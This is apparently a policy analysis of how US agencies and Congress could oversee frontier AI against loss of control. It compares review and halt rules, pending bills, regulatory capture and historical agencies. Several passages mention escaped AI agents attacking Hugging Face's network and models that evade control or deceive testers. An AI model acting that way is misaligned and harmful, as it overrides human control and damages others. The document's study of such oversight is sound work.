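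Suppose two units review each project independently, and each approves it with probability *p*. A hierarchy, which requires both approvals, approves the project with probability *p*². A polyarchy, which requires only one, approves it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². If, for illustration, each unit approves 95% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones, the hierarchy releases about 90% of the safe models and 4% of the dangerous ones. The polyarchy releases almost all the safe models but also 36% of the dangerous ones.

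In the 1984 working paper, Sah and Stiglitz judged the conditions that favor polyarchies to be more plausible. They had in mind ordinary economic projects, where a bad choice loses a limited amount of money and rejecting a good idea means a real loss. Their judgment doesn't apply to a model that might escape control, because the harm from a single bad approval could far exceed the benefit of any good one.

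If every agency must agree to release a model, any one of them can block it, but if every agency must agree to halt a model already in use, any one can keep it running. A committee can instead require some number of votes between one and all. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, worked out how the best level of consensus depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

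The table gives the results for three independent reviewers who each miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly object to 5% of safe ones. These rates are illustrative.

| Rule for halting a model | Dangerous models let through | Safe models halted |
|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer may halt it | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Two of the three must agree | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree | 48.8% | About 0.01% |

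The best rule depends on how bad it is to miss a dangerous model. Suppose one model in 100 is dangerous. Among 1,000 models, letting any one reviewer halt a model, instead of requiring two, would catch about one more dangerous model and halt about 134 more safe ones. That is a good trade if missing a dangerous model is worse than about 140 mistaken halts. Someone who thinks loss of control could kill millions of people will readily accept it, but someone who expects incidents like July's, and remembers that Anthropic's customers lost access to two models for nearly three weeks, may not.

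Developers worry that safe models are more likely to be halted when several agencies have the power to stop them. If four bodies each wrongly halt 5% of safe models, independently of one another, together they halt 18.5%. Anthropic's draft bill would address this by barring every agency except Commerce from suspending a model. Duplicate oversight also costs companies money even when no model is halted. Xiong, Wang and colleagues found in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden* that contractors' compliance costs in Chinese public-private partnerships rose with redundancy. Chinese infrastructure contracts are very different from AI development, so this finding only weakly supports the industry's complaint.

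Agreement rules have the opposite defect. If an emergency order needs five agencies to agree, and each independently agrees with probability 0.9, the order goes through 59% of the time, and no sooner than the slowest agency decides. Agencies that answer to the same president often don't decide independently, though, and if they always voted together, the order would go through 90% of the time. This correlation makes it easier for agencies to act together, but it also makes several reviewers less useful for spotting a danger. This is an argument for letting many bodies examine a model and giving very few the power to halt it.

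One compromise is to give a second agency backup power, which protects against a passive lead agency without giving both agencies equal control from the start. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, a bank regulator can recommend that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau bring an enforcement case against a large bank, and can bring the case itself if the bureau hasn't done so within 120 days. Gersen's *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street* examines the act's various ways of sharing power. For frontier AI, a 120-day wait would be useless after an AI system escaped.

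### Gaps

Additional reviewers can't help with a danger that falls outside every reviewer's mandate, because the same jurisdictional gap makes them all miss it. If 10% of dangers fall outside every mandate and three independent reviewers each miss 20% of the rest, the overall miss rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or 10.7%. Adding reviewers can't bring it below 10%.

Some gaps exist because Congress didn't foresee a problem, and others because an agency doesn't want the job. In *Designing Agencies*, Gersen (2011) notes that the evidence is mixed for political scientists' earlier assumption that agencies try to expand, and he gives examples of "under-reaching". The Environmental Protection Agency insisted that it had no jurisdiction over greenhouse gases, and the Supreme Court disagreed in 2007. The Food and Drug Administration denied for years that it could regulate tobacco before claiming that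 authority. A controversial new duty makes enemies for an agency and may come without funding, and Gersen suggests that such agencies may value their autonomy more than additional authority.

An agency that wants the job may still hesitate for legal reasons. When Gersen wrote, courts often deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute under the *Chevron* doctrine, though he noted that the Supreme Court had not settled whether this covered the limits of an agency's own jurisdiction. The Court abandoned the doctrine in 2024, so an agency that reads an old law to cover AI now has to persuade a judge that its reading is the best one.

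Keeping agencies focused can also leave gaps. Lee writes in the Administrative Law Review that an agency that sticks to its core mission needs fewer resources to coordinate its own staff, but problems that fall between agencies' core missions can lead to crises. Widening each agency's mandate reduces that danger but creates duplicated work and conflict between agencies. Congress can't eliminate all of these problems, so it has to decide which one to accept.

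In *Duplicative Delegations*, Marisam (2011) found that federal statutes very often give different agencies what could reasonably be read as the same authority. Most of this duplication is unintentional or a side effect of something else Congress wanted. He warns that duplication and conflict would be serious if every agency used all the authority it had. This implies that agencies leave much of their authority unused, so the number of agencies that could act is a poor guide to how many will. If two agencies each expect the other to handle a problem, it goes unaddressed even though both have the authority to act.

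Several agencies' mandates cover harm caused by loss of control of an AI system. If an AI agent breaks into a company's network, for example, the FBI can investigate and CISA can help the company recover. But in 2026 no federal agency had a clear statutory duty to find out beforehand whether a developer could stop its own model, or to order changes if it couldn't. Neither CAISI's voluntary tests nor the executive order's hacking benchmark created such a duty, and Commerce had based its export controls on the risk of foreign military use.

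Existing statutes, however, can be applied broadly. Biden used the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers, and the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that deceived its customers about safety. These powers might cover disclosure, but it is much harder to find one that would let an official halt an unreleased model because its developer can't control it.

New legislation won't necessarily fill the gap. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* describes the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a bill the Senate Homeland Security committee had worked on. The bill would require developers to evaluate and guard against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. An agency enforcing those requirements would have no explicit instruction to consider loss of control. Merging existing agencies wouldn't fill the gap either, because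 the merged agency would have only the powers its parts already had.

### Why Congress keeps dividing the work

Freeman and Rossi call gaps and muddled mandates pervasive and stubborn, and doubt that consolidating agencies would solve the resulting problems. One explanation for why these arrangements last is that the division serves the people who create it.

Amy Zegart made this case about national security agencies in *Flawed by Design* (1999). In her account, the officials and politicians who bargain over a new agency want to protect their own positions, and its design reflects their bargain more than its task. Her main example is the National Security Act of 1947, which created a weak defense secretary above strong services because the Navy feared losing its independence in a unified military. The new Central Intelligence Agency got limited powers partly because the military wanted to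 keep its own intelligence units. The same departments were still defending those units when Congress reorganized intelligence after 2001.

President George W. Bush resisted creating a Department of Homeland Security for months after the September 11 attacks, then proposed one in June 2002 that would absorb 22 agencies. *Crisis Bureaucracy* (2006), by Dara Kay Cohen, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Barry Weingast, argues that the merger offered the White House a benefit besides security. Many of the agencies had other jobs, such as the Coast Guard's work on marine safety and pollution. Moving them into a department devoted to terrorism without much new money would squeeze those jobs, and nobody would have to ask Congress to repeal them. Moving CAISI into a larger department would probably have a similar effect, because the new department's priorities would compete with testing for loss of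 control.

Congress combined agencies into the Department of Homeland Security in 2002 but did not consolidate its own oversight of them. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that the department's leaders appeared before 88 committees and subcommittees. Committee members gain attention, expertise and influence from the agencies they oversee, which makes them reluctant to give any up. They also tend to put new programs in those agencies, so dividing oversight among committees spreads programs across agencies.

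Foarta (2022), in *How Organizational Capacity Can Improve Electoral Accountability*, offers a more favorable theory of why overlap lasts, arguing that giving the same policy to several agencies of differing capacity can make it easier for voters to hold politicians accountable. The fight over Fable fits that theory poorly, since even insiders disagreed about which official had made the decision.

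Frontier AI is divided among committees in much the same way as among agencies.

| Federal activity | Main Senate committees | Main House committees |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's model testing | Commerce | Science |
| Export controls on AI models and chips | Banking | Foreign Affairs |
| CISA's defense of networks | Homeland Security | Homeland Security |
| NSA's classified testing | Intelligence, Armed Services | Intelligence, Armed Services |

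The Democrats who won both chambers in November 2026 began arguing about whether to handle AI in one committee before they took office. Sen. John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee, a special panel outside the standing committees, to bring discussion of AI into one place. He wrote to both candidates for Senate majority leader while withholding his endorsement. According to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, one of the candidates, Sen. Chris Van Hollen, wanted a joint committee because AI affects so many areas. Sen. Ron Wyden, who was about to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see specifics. Sen. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, said that taking the issue away from his committee and others "makes no sense".

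Cruz also said he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk, so his objection to a new committee wasn't an objection to new law. He has a fair argument about expertise too, since the Commerce Committee's staff already know NIST and a new panel would start from nothing. But a chairman protecting his committee's jurisdiction would make the same argument, so outsiders have trouble telling which motive is behind it.

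The turf motive is easier to see in the House. In October, Rep. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, had not ruled out a select panel. By November, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues describe. Jeffries had already accommodated two of them when he created a Democratic commission on AI in December 2025. Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission* (2025) listed Lofgren and Rep. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrats on the Science and the Energy and Commerce committees, as co-chairs by virtue of those positions. Lofgren, who will probably lead the Science Committee, said AI would be one of her priorities there, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*.

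In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), the liberal think tank Center for American Progress calls for a panel of both chambers to deal with AI systems that automate AI research, which it considers urgent.

The House has created select committees with and without power over legislation. In 2002 it set one up to assemble the homeland security bill. The standing committees sent in recommendations, some of which would have kept agencies they oversaw out of the new department, and the select committee decided what went into the bill that reached the floor. In 2007 Speaker Nancy Pelosi created a select committee on climate change. John Dingell, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, objected, and the new panel could hold hearings but not write legislation. The major climate bill of 2009 went through Energy and Commerce.

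An AI committee on the 2007 model would give members a place to question developers, but the standing committees would still decide which agency got the job. A committee on the 2002 model could assign the job itself. When Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen on December 1, he had not said which model he preferred or whether he wanted a new committee. Three days later, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers still hadn't decided.

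## A single dedicated regulator

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would give one regulator legal power over the companies that build the most capable models. All three would place that regulator in the Commerce Department, under a secretary whom the president can dismiss, so none would create a fully independent agency.

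### From coverage to appeal

A regulator's authority depends on whom its statute covers. According to Broadband Breakfast, Lieu's kill switch bill would cover a system that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, at US cloud prices, and earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Those figures are fairly easy to check, but a model in its first months on the market has no previous year of revenue. On that wording, the bill would give the government no authority over a model while it was newest and least understood.

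The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July would give larger developers more duties. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model's capabilities, intended uses and risks. Large developers would also report catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally, and very large developers would have duties involving outside verifiers. As the technology changed, the regulator could adjust the coverage thresholds without a new act of Congress.

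The regulator then writes standards. A federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take public comments, answer the important ones and defend the final rule in court, which can take years. For frontier AI, deciding what the rule should require is even harder. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed OpenAI's proposed federal framework and found that its most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, relied on methods that did not yet exist.

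*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, proposes certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of its models, because a model's safety certificate can soon go out of date. Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. An agency could start certifying processes sooner than models, but a company with excellent procedures can still build a model that evades control.

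A regulator needs access to a company's staff and records to check anything. OpenAI's voluntary program shows how narrow access can be when the company sets the terms. In September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and in November OpenAI named four organizations whose staff would be embedded there. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, as saying that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo Research, one of the four, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI said it expected to deepen these relationships over time. A statute could let inspectors interview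 anyone and demand any relevant record, with penalties for refusing.

Government employees or licensed private organizations can run the tests. Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. Private testers can expand faster and offer higher salaries, but someone has to choose and pay them. Nguyen and her co-authors compare evaluators paid by the companies they evaluate to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated.

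The statute has to settle what happens if the regulator makes no decision after testing a model. Under a licensing system, the developer can't release the model without an answer, but if the government only has the power to block models, the developer can go ahead. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act falls between the two. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a 30-day NSA review, with a possible 30-day extension, after which the developer may deploy if the government has missed its deadline. This protects companies from government delays, but it would also reward developers for answering questions slowly unless the deadline were paused while the NSA waited for documents.

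Penalties have to be large enough to matter to very rich companies. The July FRONTIER Act set a maximum of $1 million per violation per day. One violation lasting a year would cost at most $365 million, less than the $500 million a year that a system must earn before Lieu's bill would cover it.

Finally, the developer can appeal to a court, which would decide whether the regulator stayed within the statute and had adequate reasons. The difficult choice is whether a halt takes effect before or after the appeal, and aviation law offers a workable answer. When the Federal Aviation Administration revokes a pilot's or airline's certificate in an emergency, the order takes effect at once. The holder has 48 hours to ask a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether there was an emergency. The board must rule on that question within five days and on the whole case within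 60. A similar rule for frontier AI would avoid the delay in Anthropic's draft, which requires a court order before a halt, and would have given Anthropic a quick hearing when Commerce forced it to withdraw Fable.

### Three bills in the Commerce Department

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* and rate SAFE the strongest. The FRONTIER column's entry on self-improvement audits comes from a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize.

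| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
| Regulator's location | Commerce | Commerce | Commerce |
| Who tests | Government evaluators embedded in the companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
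| Power to block | Commerce secretary may block a release | No release without approval | Government may block dangerous models |
| Limits on pace | Regulator may cap growth in capabilities or inputs | No direct limit | No direct limit, but audits and disclosure for AI that improves AI |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

SAFE's evaluators would test models before internal deployment as well as before release. That is the most important difference for loss of control, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running an unreleased model. SAFE would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, so a company could sue the developer if an escaped agent damaged its network.

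SAFE is also the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. CAISI could require a company to specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. A cap on inputs such as computing would probably be easier to enforce, because computing is easier to measure than capabilities. On November 30, Amodei proposed a simpler limit, under which a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that critics thought even this was too weak. Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Sen. Bernie Sanders would permanently ban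 "superintelligent" AI.

SAFE's biggest weakness is that most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it became law. If a president signed it on July 1, 2027, they would begin on January 1, 2029, less than three weeks before the next inauguration. The Commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but until the other measures began, the secretary would have no federal standard for deciding when to stop a model, much like Lutnick in June 2026.

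MONITOR would establish a full licensing system, which Hashim and colleagues see as a formal version of what the Trump administration was already doing. Schiff introduced the bill on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Any bill that hasn't passed lapses when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors of all three will have to reintroduce them.

The FRONTIER Act has the longest history, having grown out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft released on June 4. Under that draft, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), large developers would have to write and carry out plans for addressing risks before releasing new models, and states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years. The draft also provides for licensing independent verification organizations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's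 *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, and the FRONTIER Act kept this idea.

The ban on state laws drew the sharpest objections. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but said it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so much state law. The July FRONTIER Act narrowed the ban to new state obligations on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. A Senate draft in September would have let Washington block unsafe models and imposed a duty of care on developers, but it would also have overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By November 19, Trahan had changed FRONTIER to override only weaker state laws and keep those that were more protective. Obernolte had not formally joined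 the new version.

Her bill is still the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a forum post about the July text, objects that the bill barely provides for the Commerce office that would carry it out. That one office would license the verifiers, write rules for their reports, review confidential incident reports, revise the thresholds, collect fees and advise the secretary on emergency orders. An office with broad duties and too few staff would depend heavily on what developers and their verifiers told it.

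### One owner or many sector regulators

The best argument for a single regulator is that everybody would know who was responsible. After Commerce forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable, even insiders didn't know. With one regulator, Congress could question the person who made the decision, and a developer whose model had escaped would know whom to call. Companies want this too. In July, a Bloomberg article carried by Claims Journal reported that Silicon Valley leaders had complained about the ad hoc way the administration was slowing releases.

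A single regulator would also keep scarce experts together. If the government divided CAISI's 30 or so employees among five agencies, each would have about six. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that models become harder to oversee as they get more powerful, which is a reason to pool the people who can oversee them.

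The White House took the opposite position in its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence of March 2026. The framework urged Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", as quoted in *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists. The White House preferred existing agencies that know their own industries, along with industry-led standards. Skeptics of a single AI agency had made much the same case in 2023. A general regulator might also give a medical device maker instructions that conflicted with those of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

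Advocates of a federal regulator reply that sector agencies have no power inside AI laboratories, where loss of control begins. Congress can avoid most of the duplication by limiting the regulator to overseeing how companies build, test and contain frontier models. Hospitals, banks and carmakers would still answer to their own regulators for how they use those models. Some overlap would remain. If a model had a flaw that mattered only in medicine, both the AI regulator and the FDA would have grounds to act.

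The White House soon moved away from its framework, first with Executive Order 14409 and then in July, when the administration was considering a dedicated regulator.

### Capture, delay and a single point of failure

Regulatory capture means that an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and have it designed for their own benefit. Frontier AI has several of the conditions that make capture likely. There are only five to ten large developers, they know far more than the government about their own models, and they can pay a good evaluator much more than a federal salary.

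Companies can also influence a regulator before it exists. In October, Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than FRONTIER and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is under existing law. Six weeks later, Amodei's outline called for government authority to block models judged unsafe. That is a large improvement, but it shows how much the details of a company's proposals can vary while its public commitment to safety stays the same.

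A September paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, warned about capture and "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Regulatory moats are rules that large companies can afford to follow and new competitors can't. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) adds that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

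A dedicated agency is more exposed to capture than sector regulators are, because all its information and many of its employees' future jobs come from one small industry. Barring evaluators from joining a developer for a year or two after they leave would help, though it would make recruitment somewhat harder. Publishing test results would probably help more, because outside researchers could then notice if the regulator had become lenient.

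Slow testing is a more manageable problem than critics suggest. Suppose five to ten developers each release four covered models a year, and each review takes 30 days. The regulator would conduct 20 to 40 reviews a year, with about two or three under way at any time. Tests before internal deployment could multiply the number of reviews, but it would still be small compared with the caseload of most federal safety agencies. Delay is likely in writing the standards, so SAFE's 18 months matter more than the length of any single review.

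If a single regulator misses a danger, no other agency has the job of finding it, and a White House that wanted to suppress a test result would have to pressure only one office. The three bills would reduce these risks by leaving stronger state laws in place, and the July FRONTIER Act would also let state attorneys general choose to receive incident reports and enforce its penalties. MONITOR and FRONTIER would spread testing among several verifiers, but the verifiers might all miss the same danger if they used the same methods.

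### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Commerce Department promotes American business, including AI exports, so a safety regulator there would report to an official with a strong reason to help the companies the regulator supervises. Congress has dealt with that conflict before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to both encourage private nuclear power and protect the public from it. Lawmakers thought this combination was sensible because the commission had nearly all the experts and there was almost no industry yet to regulate.

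By the early 1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) two jobs, promoting nuclear power and regulating it, were in open conflict. Small-scale tests in Idaho had raised doubts about whether emergency cooling water would reach an overheating reactor core. The AEC held hearings on the problem in 1972 and 1973, and engineers from its own laboratories criticized its safety rules. Congress responded with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which abolished the AEC. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, and a separate agency took over research, promotion and weapons.

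The split removed the formal conflict, but much of the old culture remained because the NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC and that the agency had sometimes favored the industry's convenience over safety. The Kemeny commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, because nobody was clearly in charge. President Carter kept the five-member NRC but gave its chairman more power.

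Critics of the NRC draw the opposite lesson, that a regulator with no duty to promote an industry will slowly stifle it. The NRC approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. Much of that gap came from weak growth in electricity demand, high interest rates and huge cost overruns, so it is poor evidence of the regulator's own effect. But a safety agency is blamed for accidents and gets little credit for useful products, which gives it a reason to delay.

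CAISI's position is rather like the AEC's in 1954, because much of the government's expertise sits in a department that wants the industry to grow. Congress could start the regulator there and move it out later. The nuclear example suggests that the move could take a long time, since 20 years passed between the 1954 act and the AEC's split, and that the staff would bring with them the culture formed in the meantime.

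### What independence is worth

Political pressure on CAISI was already visible. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its staff, now working under the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had begun answering informally to a White House office. Moving the center out of Commerce might not have prevented this, because a president controls an agency mainly through his power to fire its leaders.

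Congress has traditionally limited that power by creating commissions whose members serve fixed terms and can be removed only for reasons such as neglect or misconduct. The Supreme Court upheld this protection for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935, but in *Seila Law* in 2020 it held that Congress could not give the same protection to the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Courts would almost certainly reject it for the single head of an AI regulator too, so Kemeny's remedy of a single clear leader would make the regulator less independent.

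Commissioners' protection from being fired is now weak too. In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democrat on the Federal Trade Commission, without accusing her of misconduct. That September the Supreme Court let the firing take effect while it considered, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. At the December argument, most justices seemed inclined to side with the president. Trump also fired Christopher Hanson, a member of the NRC, in June 2025, and he has ordered independent agencies to submit their major rules to the White House for review. Anyone designing an AI commission should assume that presidents will be able to remove its members.

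Independence would still have some value, but Congress would have to create it by other means. A statute can require the regulator to publish its test results by a fixed date, and a court can enforce that duty whoever runs the agency. Funding the regulator through fees can protect its budget from a hostile White House. State attorneys general don't work for the president, so they could still enforce the law after a purge in Washington. A president who fired the regulator's head would also need the Senate to confirm a permanent successor, though he could often leave an acting official in place for months.

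None of this would make a reluctant regulator block a dangerous model. Courts can order an agency to publish a report much more easily than they can order it to reach a particular judgment about risk. Presidential control also has a legitimate purpose, since voters can hold a president responsible for a bad decision but can't vote out a commissioner.

### A regulator that the industry pays for

One proposal would move most of the work outside government, to a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private nonprofit that supervises more than 3,000 brokerage firms and is funded by their fees. Federal law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

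On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body of this kind for frontier AI. Companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and would be required to sell in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Industry would pay for staff and computing, and independent technical experts would sit on the board. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the plan.

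Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar idea for a regulator that would report to the SEC. Bessent had helped develop the idea and Wiles was considering it, but Trump had not yet seen it. Bloomberg did not specify how the body would be funded, what it would test or what the SEC would do. When the six companies signed their voluntary accord in September, Trump encouraged "self-policing".

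Hassabis's plan addresses loss of control more fully than Executive Order 14409 because it would also test for deception, but its 30-day window has the same gap as the order: it misses models that developers use only internally. Nguyen and colleagues would close this gap by requiring companies to commit several years of funding and access to their internal models in the same agreement, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either one. Industry money would pay only for shared testing tools, not for the people who define what "safe" means.

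Funding would be a bigger problem for an AI body than for FINRA, which has thousands of members, so no single firm can do it much damage by withholding fees. If six AI companies paid equal shares, each would supply about 17% of the budget, and two together could threaten a third of it. An AI body with early access to every leading model would also hold secrets unlike any FINRA has held. It would be an obvious target for foreign spies, and some of its findings would be classified.

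Its legal power to act quickly is also doubtful. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held, in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, that FINRA probably could not expel a member firm before the SEC could review the decision, because a private body can't exercise government power without an agency supervising it. An AI body that tried to halt a model on its own authority would probably meet the same objection. The SEC, which has no experience judging whether a model is dangerous, would have to review the halt while the model was still running.

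## A lead agency with support from other agencies

Congress or the president could name an existing agency to lead the others on frontier AI instead of creating a regulator. The term "lead agency" has no fixed meaning in American law. Some lead agencies can do little more than call meetings, while others can veto another department's decision.

### What leading means in law

In an environmental review of a project that needs permits from several agencies, the lead agency sets the schedule and supervises one study for all of them, but each agency still decides on its own permit. A lead agency has more power if its standards bind the others. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on radioactive releases from nuclear waste sites, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may not license a site on terms inconsistent with those limits.

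The consequences of one agency disregarding another matter more than the title of lead agency. Freeman and Rossi describe a range of legal instruments for sharing decisions, and some are much easier to ignore than others.

| Instrument | Example | Can an agency ignore the other's view? |
|---|---|---|
| Optional consultation | EPA "may consult" other agencies when it registers a pesticide | Yes |
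| Mandatory consultation | Agencies comment on each other's environmental impact statements | Mostly, because there is usually no duty to answer each comment |
| Required public reply | EPA must publish timely comments from two departments on its pesticide rules, with its answers | It can disagree, but a court can review its reasons |
| Default position | Federal energy regulators follow other agencies' advice on hydropower licenses | Only if the advice conflicts with the law, and with published findings |
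| Concurrence | The Interior Department needs EPA's agreement to its rules on coal mining waste | No |
| Memorandum of understanding | Nine agencies agreed in 2006 to coordinate permits for power lines | Usually, because courts rarely enforce these agreements |
| Joint rule | EPA and the highway safety agency set car standards together in 2010 | No, unless the agencies go through a new rulemaking or Congress steps in |

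A legal duty to consult can give the consulted agency more power than the word suggests. The Endangered Species Act only requires agencies to consult federal wildlife officials before major actions, yet those officials have something close to a veto, because an agency that disregards them risks penalties and may lose in court. Without consequences like these, an agency can easily meet a consultation requirement on paper only. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director must consult several officials before deciding which models count as covered, but he doesn't have to answer their objections.

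Memoranda of understanding, which are written agreements between agencies, are the most common instrument and one of the weakest. In 2005 Congress, frustrated by delays in approving power lines across federal land, told the Energy Department to coordinate the permits. Energy and eight other agencies signed a memorandum the next year that confirmed its lead, but companies still went from one agency to the next for approval. In 2009 the agencies signed a new agreement that moved the lead from Energy, which wanted the lines built, to the Interior and Agriculture departments, which managed the land and could grant the permits. The agreement also set deadlines and a single record for all the reviews. No agency has an equivalent power to grant permits for frontier AI.

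Agencies can also lend each other staff. Under a 2010 agreement, the Pentagon and Homeland Security assigned senior people to work together on cybersecurity under the auspices of the NSA. Freeman and Rossi note that advice from other agencies often arrives after the main analysis is finished, and they recommend joint teams from the start. Borrowing staff would suit CAISI, which has about 30 employees and can't hire experts in every field. The weakness is that the lending agency can recall the staff it lends.

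Joint rules are the most binding form of coordination, but they made up only 3.9% of federal rules in 2010. They can also be slow when many agencies take part. The Dodd-Frank Act gave six agencies 270 days to write a joint rule requiring lenders to keep some of the risk of the loans they sold to investors. The agencies finished in October 2014, more than four years after the act passed, even though the Treasury secretary was responsible for coordinating them. CAISI and the NSA cannot write a joint rule for AI developers, because each agency must already have the power to make rules on the subject, and neither does.

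### Biotechnology since 1986

In the early 1980s companies wanted to release genetically engineered organisms outdoors, but no federal statute dealt with them specifically. The Reagan administration decided against a new law, and in June 1986 the White House science office published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided products among agencies by use. The FDA took food and drugs, EPA took pesticides and some microbes, and the Agriculture Department took plants that might become pests. Where two agencies had jurisdiction, the framework named a lead agency and called for coordinated reviews. For example, EPA led on engineered microbes used as pesticides, but Agriculture also had a role if they could harm plants.

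The system started quickly because every agency used powers it already had. It also allowed the industry to grow, and engineered varieties now account for more than 90% of American corn and soybeans.

Problems arose where one agency's work ended and another's began. In 1998 the EPA approved StarLink, an engineered corn, for animal feed but not for people, because it could not rule out allergic reactions. In 2000 an advocacy group found traces in taco shells. The FDA had to get the food off the market, companies recalled hundreds of products, and the Agriculture Department bought back contaminated seed. Federal health researchers found no evidence that StarLink had caused the allergic reactions people reported. The EPA had imposed the restriction but had no practical way to keep StarLink separate from other corn after harvest. It later stopped approving crops for feed alone.

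A dispute over engineered livestock tested the assignment of lead agencies. In December 2020 the Department of Agriculture proposed taking over most oversight of these animals from the FDA. The next month, in the last days of Trump's first term, it signed a memorandum on the transfer with the FDA's parent department, although the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, publicly refused to support it. The Biden administration did not carry out the transfer, so the FDA, which had the statutory authority and the reviewers, kept its role. In 2025 it approved a pig with edited genes that resists a viral disease.

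Old statutes also left gaps. In 2011 the Agriculture Department concluded that it had no authority over a grass engineered to survive weedkiller, because the developer had used no genetic material from a plant pest. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2008 that the three agencies had no coordinated way to monitor engineered crops after they went on sale. It counted six known unauthorized releases into food, feed or crops, found no evidence that they had harmed anyone's health, and expected more releases. A National Academies committee concluded in 2017 that the framework was flexible, but that some products might fall outside any agency's clear authority and a surge of new products could be more than the reviewers could handle.

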